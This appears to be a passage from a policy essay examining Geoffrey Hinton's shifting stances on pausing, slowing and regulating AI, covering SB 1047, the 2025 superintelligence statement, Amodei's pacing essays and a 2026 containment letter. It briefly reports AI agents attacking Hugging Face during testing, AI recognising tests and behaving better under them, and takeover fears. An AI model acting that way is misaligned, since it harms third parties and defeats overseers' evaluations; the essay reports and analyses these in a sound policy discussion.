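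If capabilities depended only on spending, Hinton's quota would delay them by nearly as much as the six-month pause proposed in the letter. Bengio and colleagues say that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. A company that moved a third of its spending from capabilities to safety would have to increase its remaining capabilities spending by half to return to the original level. At that growth rate, this would take between four and five months.

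A quota would also be harder to check than a cap on training runs. An inspector would have to decide what each piece of work was for, and companies would have a strong incentive to label ordinary product improvements as safety research. Making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably, for example, can serve both safety and product development.

### Whether research can succeed in time

The signatories of the pause letter wanted labs to use the six months for safety work. Hinton's claim that speed is not the main point is therefore convincing only if safety research can finish before superintelligence arrives.

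Suppose the research needs 3,000 researcher-years, superintelligence is five years away, and 200 people are working on the problem. They will complete 1,000 researcher-years, a third of what is needed. Tripling either the number of researchers or the time would close the gap. The six-month pause the letter requested would add only 100 researcher-years, so on these numbers Hinton is right to care more about effort than about the pause. But hiring more people can't speed up some research, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. A long delay becomes more valuable as the share of such research grows.

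Hinton's remarks suggest a further argument against stopping early, although he has not presented it as one. He told BNN Bloomberg that it would be wise to do many experiments on AI when it is "slightly less smart than us", while people still have a chance of staying in control. Researchers could not have done those experiments on GPT-4 if, as he believed, it was still well short of that level. This is a reason to pause later, once such systems exist, until the experiments are finished. Without a pause at that point, the time for them could be very short.

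In June 2024 Hinton gave AI an even chance of becoming more intelligent than people within 20 years. In an October 2026 interview, which the Chinese site 虎嗅网 summarises in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare regulation and safety testing. By November 2026 he was saying that people inside the big companies feared superintelligence would arrive within the next few years.

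AI may speed up safety research. In the same interview, Hinton described giving GPT an algorithm he had thought of 30 years earlier. Within minutes it had designed and run experiments that would once have taken him about a week, though he still had to choose the problem and interpret the results. But companies can use the same tools to build stronger models, so faster research helps safety only if enough of it is about safety.

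Bengio and colleagues concede that they "do not know if technical work can fundamentally solve these challenges in time", and that if safety remains too difficult, governments will need extreme measures to stop developers cutting corners. At EmTech in May 2023, Hinton said he wished he had a simple solution, and added, "I'm not sure there is a solution." If there isn't one, spending a third of every budget on looking for a solution will not make superintelligence safe, and the only protection left is not to build it.

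## The limits on AI development that Hinton has supported

Hinton did not sign the pause letter, but he has supported limits on AI development since the week his departure from Google became public. These range from requiring companies to test their models before release to banning anyone from building superintelligence.

### Early statements and the California bill

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that companies should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it. In one respect, this was stricter than the pause letter. A company that followed his advice would have had to stop at once, and it could not have resumed after six months if control was still unsolved. But he did not propose forcing companies to comply.

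He also signed an open letter that month, the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released on 30 May. The signatories declared in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask anyone to stop any work, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign. Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, and Hassabis, who had refused to, both signed this one. So Hinton objected to the pause letter's request, not to open letters in general.

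In 2024 Hinton backed SB 1047, a California bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and have a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. California's attorney general could have sued violators for penalties.

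Hinton said the bill took "a very sensible approach" to balancing the promise of AI against its risks, and that it was critical to have "legislation with real teeth". In a letter that August, he, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and said smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

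Hinton supported the California bill even though it could not have controlled what laboratories in China trained, so he does not insist that every rival accept a limit before anyone does. The bill would have restricted developers much less than a halt, because they could have kept training larger models as long as they managed the risks. It also relied partly on a shutdown mechanism, which he expects to fail against systems smarter than people.

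### The 2025 statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, and this time Hinton signed. The other signatories included Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

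They did not limit the prohibition to particular companies or countries, or say who would enforce it or judge whether developers had met the two conditions. Scientific consensus is hard to define in a field where LeCun and Bengio disagree about whether the danger is real. If it means near-unanimity, a few dissenters could keep the prohibition in force indefinitely. If a large majority is enough, whether there is a consensus depends on who counts as an expert. Researchers at the leading companies know the most about these systems but also have the most to gain from building them.

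The 2025 statement's requirement of public agreement goes beyond safety, since people could reject a superintelligence that scientists considered harmless. Developers would therefore need that agreement before building even the caring superintelligence that Hinton proposes.

### Amodei's essay and the slowdown debate

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

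Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check safety practices and training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for anyone else. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast capabilities advance, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's. Amodei was calling for a slowdown rather than a pause, and said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

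The evaluators partly address Hinton's doubts about verification, because people working inside a company can learn what a training run is for. But they can do so only where the company or its government lets them in, and Amodei expected verification to be a serious problem in any agreement with authoritarian states.

Amodei also argued that a pause "made little sense" in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about alignment by studying them. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is good on technical research but weaker against the pause letter, whose signatories also wanted time for rules, audits and new public authorities. Governments could have started this work when models were at GPT-4's level, and Amodei's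 plan now depends on several of those measures.

Two days after the essay appeared, Hinton told ABC Radio National in Australia that Amodei's warning was sensible. He said most experts now expected AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). He said nobody knew whether people could control such systems, and he thought it would be foolish to build them before somebody had solved that problem. He had told the New York Times something similar in 2023, but he now also backed a proposal to slow down.

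Other company heads gave Amodei quick but limited support. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to one of the proposals, embedded evaluators, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Accepting evaluators does not oblige a company to slow down. Joe Benton, who had just left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies were "trapped in a race to build superintelligence", in which less conscientious people would replace anyone who stopped. According to Ma, Hinton, who has described the same trap since 2023, told The Atlantic later that month that the companies' support for a slowdown was better than nothing but not good enough, and that the government needed independent evaluators to test models.

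Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that "all of [Hinton's] predictions have been wrong", and he called Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity "not grounded on science". Nvidia sells most of the chips that companies use to train advanced models, so a slowdown could cost it a lot. Still, Hinton has made at least one well-known bad forecast. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten.

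He also partly agrees with Huang about the number. On ABC Radio he said that people were estimating the danger by instinct, and that the honest range ran from well above 1% to well below 99%. He replied to Huang that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), which takes the reply from a Guardian interview. That argument doesn't need an exact figure and would hold even at 1%. *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quotes him as giving 1% as the chance of destruction in October, which is hard to reconcile with what he had said on ABC Radio five weeks earlier.

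Huang and Hinton are closer on what companies should do. Huang told Klein that laboratories should not ship AI they lack control over. Hinton wants a similar rule, but he wants the government's evaluators to decide whether a laboratory has enough control.

By November the differences between Hinton and Amodei were also clearer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for legislation with speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their successors without human help. But he described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Hinton told Channel 4 News in November that the argument about China did not convince him.

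Amodei and the signatories of the 2025 statement also disagree about the burden of proof. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The signatories wanted developers of superintelligence to wait until scientists agreed that it was safe. When the evidence is unclear, work could continue under Amodei's rule but not under theirs. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That is a serious gap if the decision to continue rests on this belief.

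### Testing AI as regulators test medicines

Hinton prefers to model AI regulation on the approval of medicines. In the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Hinton spoke at a closed briefing for senators on 16 September 2026, and he told The Atlantic that this comparison had resonated with them.

He does not regard such a rule as a way of stopping AI. In the same interview, he said that the purpose of regulation is "not to stop people developing things", and that it should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. He made a similar point by video link to a conference in Geneva in 2026, saying that opponents of regulation describe it as a brake and that huge investments were going into persuading the public of this (Digital Journal, 2026). But a regulator that can refuse approval would still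 block the sale of every company's next model if no company could show that its model was safe.

A rule about release would affect training less. Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every four months and each one needs six months of testing. Customers would get every model six months late, but they would still get a new one every four months, and the company would finish training the next model before the regulator approved the last. Requiring approval would slow the growth of capabilities much more if the company had to wait for it before starting another training run.

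Medicines also differ from AI in ways that make approval easier. An AI system may recognise a test and behave better during it, which a drug can't do. A dangerous drug usually harms some of the patients in a trial, while there is still time to withdraw it, but Hinton told The Guardian that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance". An AI system can also do damage before a company releases it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, which a rule about release would not cover.

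### The October 2026 containment letter

On 13 October 2026 Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries proposed rules for that earlier stage. They wanted laboratories to keep models capable of cyberattacks isolated from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, eventually to be made public. They also wanted organisations developing or testing such models to adopt strict standards immediately, while governments worked on formal oversight.

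The signatories argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House accord on safety measures, but it had no formal means of enforcement. A few days before the letter, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. LeCun did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. His view is still compatible with much of what the scientists asked for, because engineering failures are a good reason to have engineering standards.

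Containment fits Hinton's account of competition better than a halt does, because a laboratory can isolate a model and keep improving it. But containment would be difficult to enforce, because inspectors can't tell from a building's power use whether a model inside is connected to the internet. The international body would need people in the laboratories, much like Amodei's evaluators, and some governments would probably refuse to admit them.

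### Whether his positions fit together

In May 2023 Hinton called it silly to sign petitions asking developers to stop, but in October 2025 he signed one from the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. He does not appear to have explained publicly why he refused to sign the letter but signed the later petition. The terms of the measures he has supported suggest some possible reasons.

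| Measure | What would stop, and for whom | Until when | Who would enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remark on scaling, May 2023 | Further scaling up by AI companies | They understand whether they can control the result | Nobody named |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing | No limit set | Nobody |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Release of a very expensive model that posed an unreasonable risk | Its developer had reduced the risk | California's attorney general |
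| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence by anyone | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Nobody named |
| Amodei's slowdown, September 2026 | Nothing, but leading companies would improve models more slowly | Safety work keeps up | Companies at first, then governments |
| Medicine-style approval, September 2026 | Release of models that companies have not shown to be safe | The model passes its tests | A government, using independent evaluators |
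| Containment letter, October 2026 | Outside network access for models capable of cyberattacks | No end date given | A new international body |

One possible explanation is that the 2025 statement had a narrower target than the pause letter. It would have let companies keep improving chatbots and medical AI, so Hinton's argument that AI is too useful to stop hardly applies to it. The statement also concerned AI takeover, the one danger on which he had expected the United States and China to cooperate. But nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, so a regulator would have to stop developers some way short of it. As the technology advances, that limit comes closer to a ban on the next model. The narrower target doesn't remove the competition either, since several of the leading companies are trying to build superintelligence.

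The 2025 statement also set conditions instead of a date, which fits Hinton's view that speed is not the main point. A six-month halt ends whether or not anyone has learned to control AI, but the 2025 prohibition would end only when scientists agreed that somebody had. In his 2023 remark on scaling and his 2026 ABC interview, Hinton also spoke of conditions instead of dates, so this is probably the most stable part of his position. It explains why he would prefer the 2025 text, but not why he thought the request realistic, because a halt with no end date would require much more of competing companies than a six-month one.

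Hinton may have signed the call for a prohibition without thinking one was realistic. People can sign a statement because they think something ought to happen, even if they don't expect it to. The dates support this reading, since he signed only four months after telling Bartlett that China would not slow down. But in 2023 he had rejected this use of a petition, calling it silly to sign while allowing that stopping might be sensible. If this reading is right, he must have come to see more value in petitions. That is plausible, because by 2025 he was calling on the public to put pressure on governments, and a statement with famous signatories can help with that.

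The strongest evidence that Hinton changed his mind is on slowing AI development. In 2024 he did not think a slowdown would solve the problem. In September 2026 he supported Amodei's call for one, and in November Kennedy placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down fast. His sense of urgency had grown, and in October 2026 he told The Guardian that people had only "a couple of years to adapt". A slowdown had also become less far-fetched, as company heads were asking for one and the White House was taking steps towards an incident hotline with China. These political changes can't explain why he signed the 2025 statement, because they came almost a year later.

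Hinton's view on whether AI is worth having at all has hardly changed. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* quotes a remark from November 2026 almost the same as one he made on The New Yorker's radio programme three years earlier.
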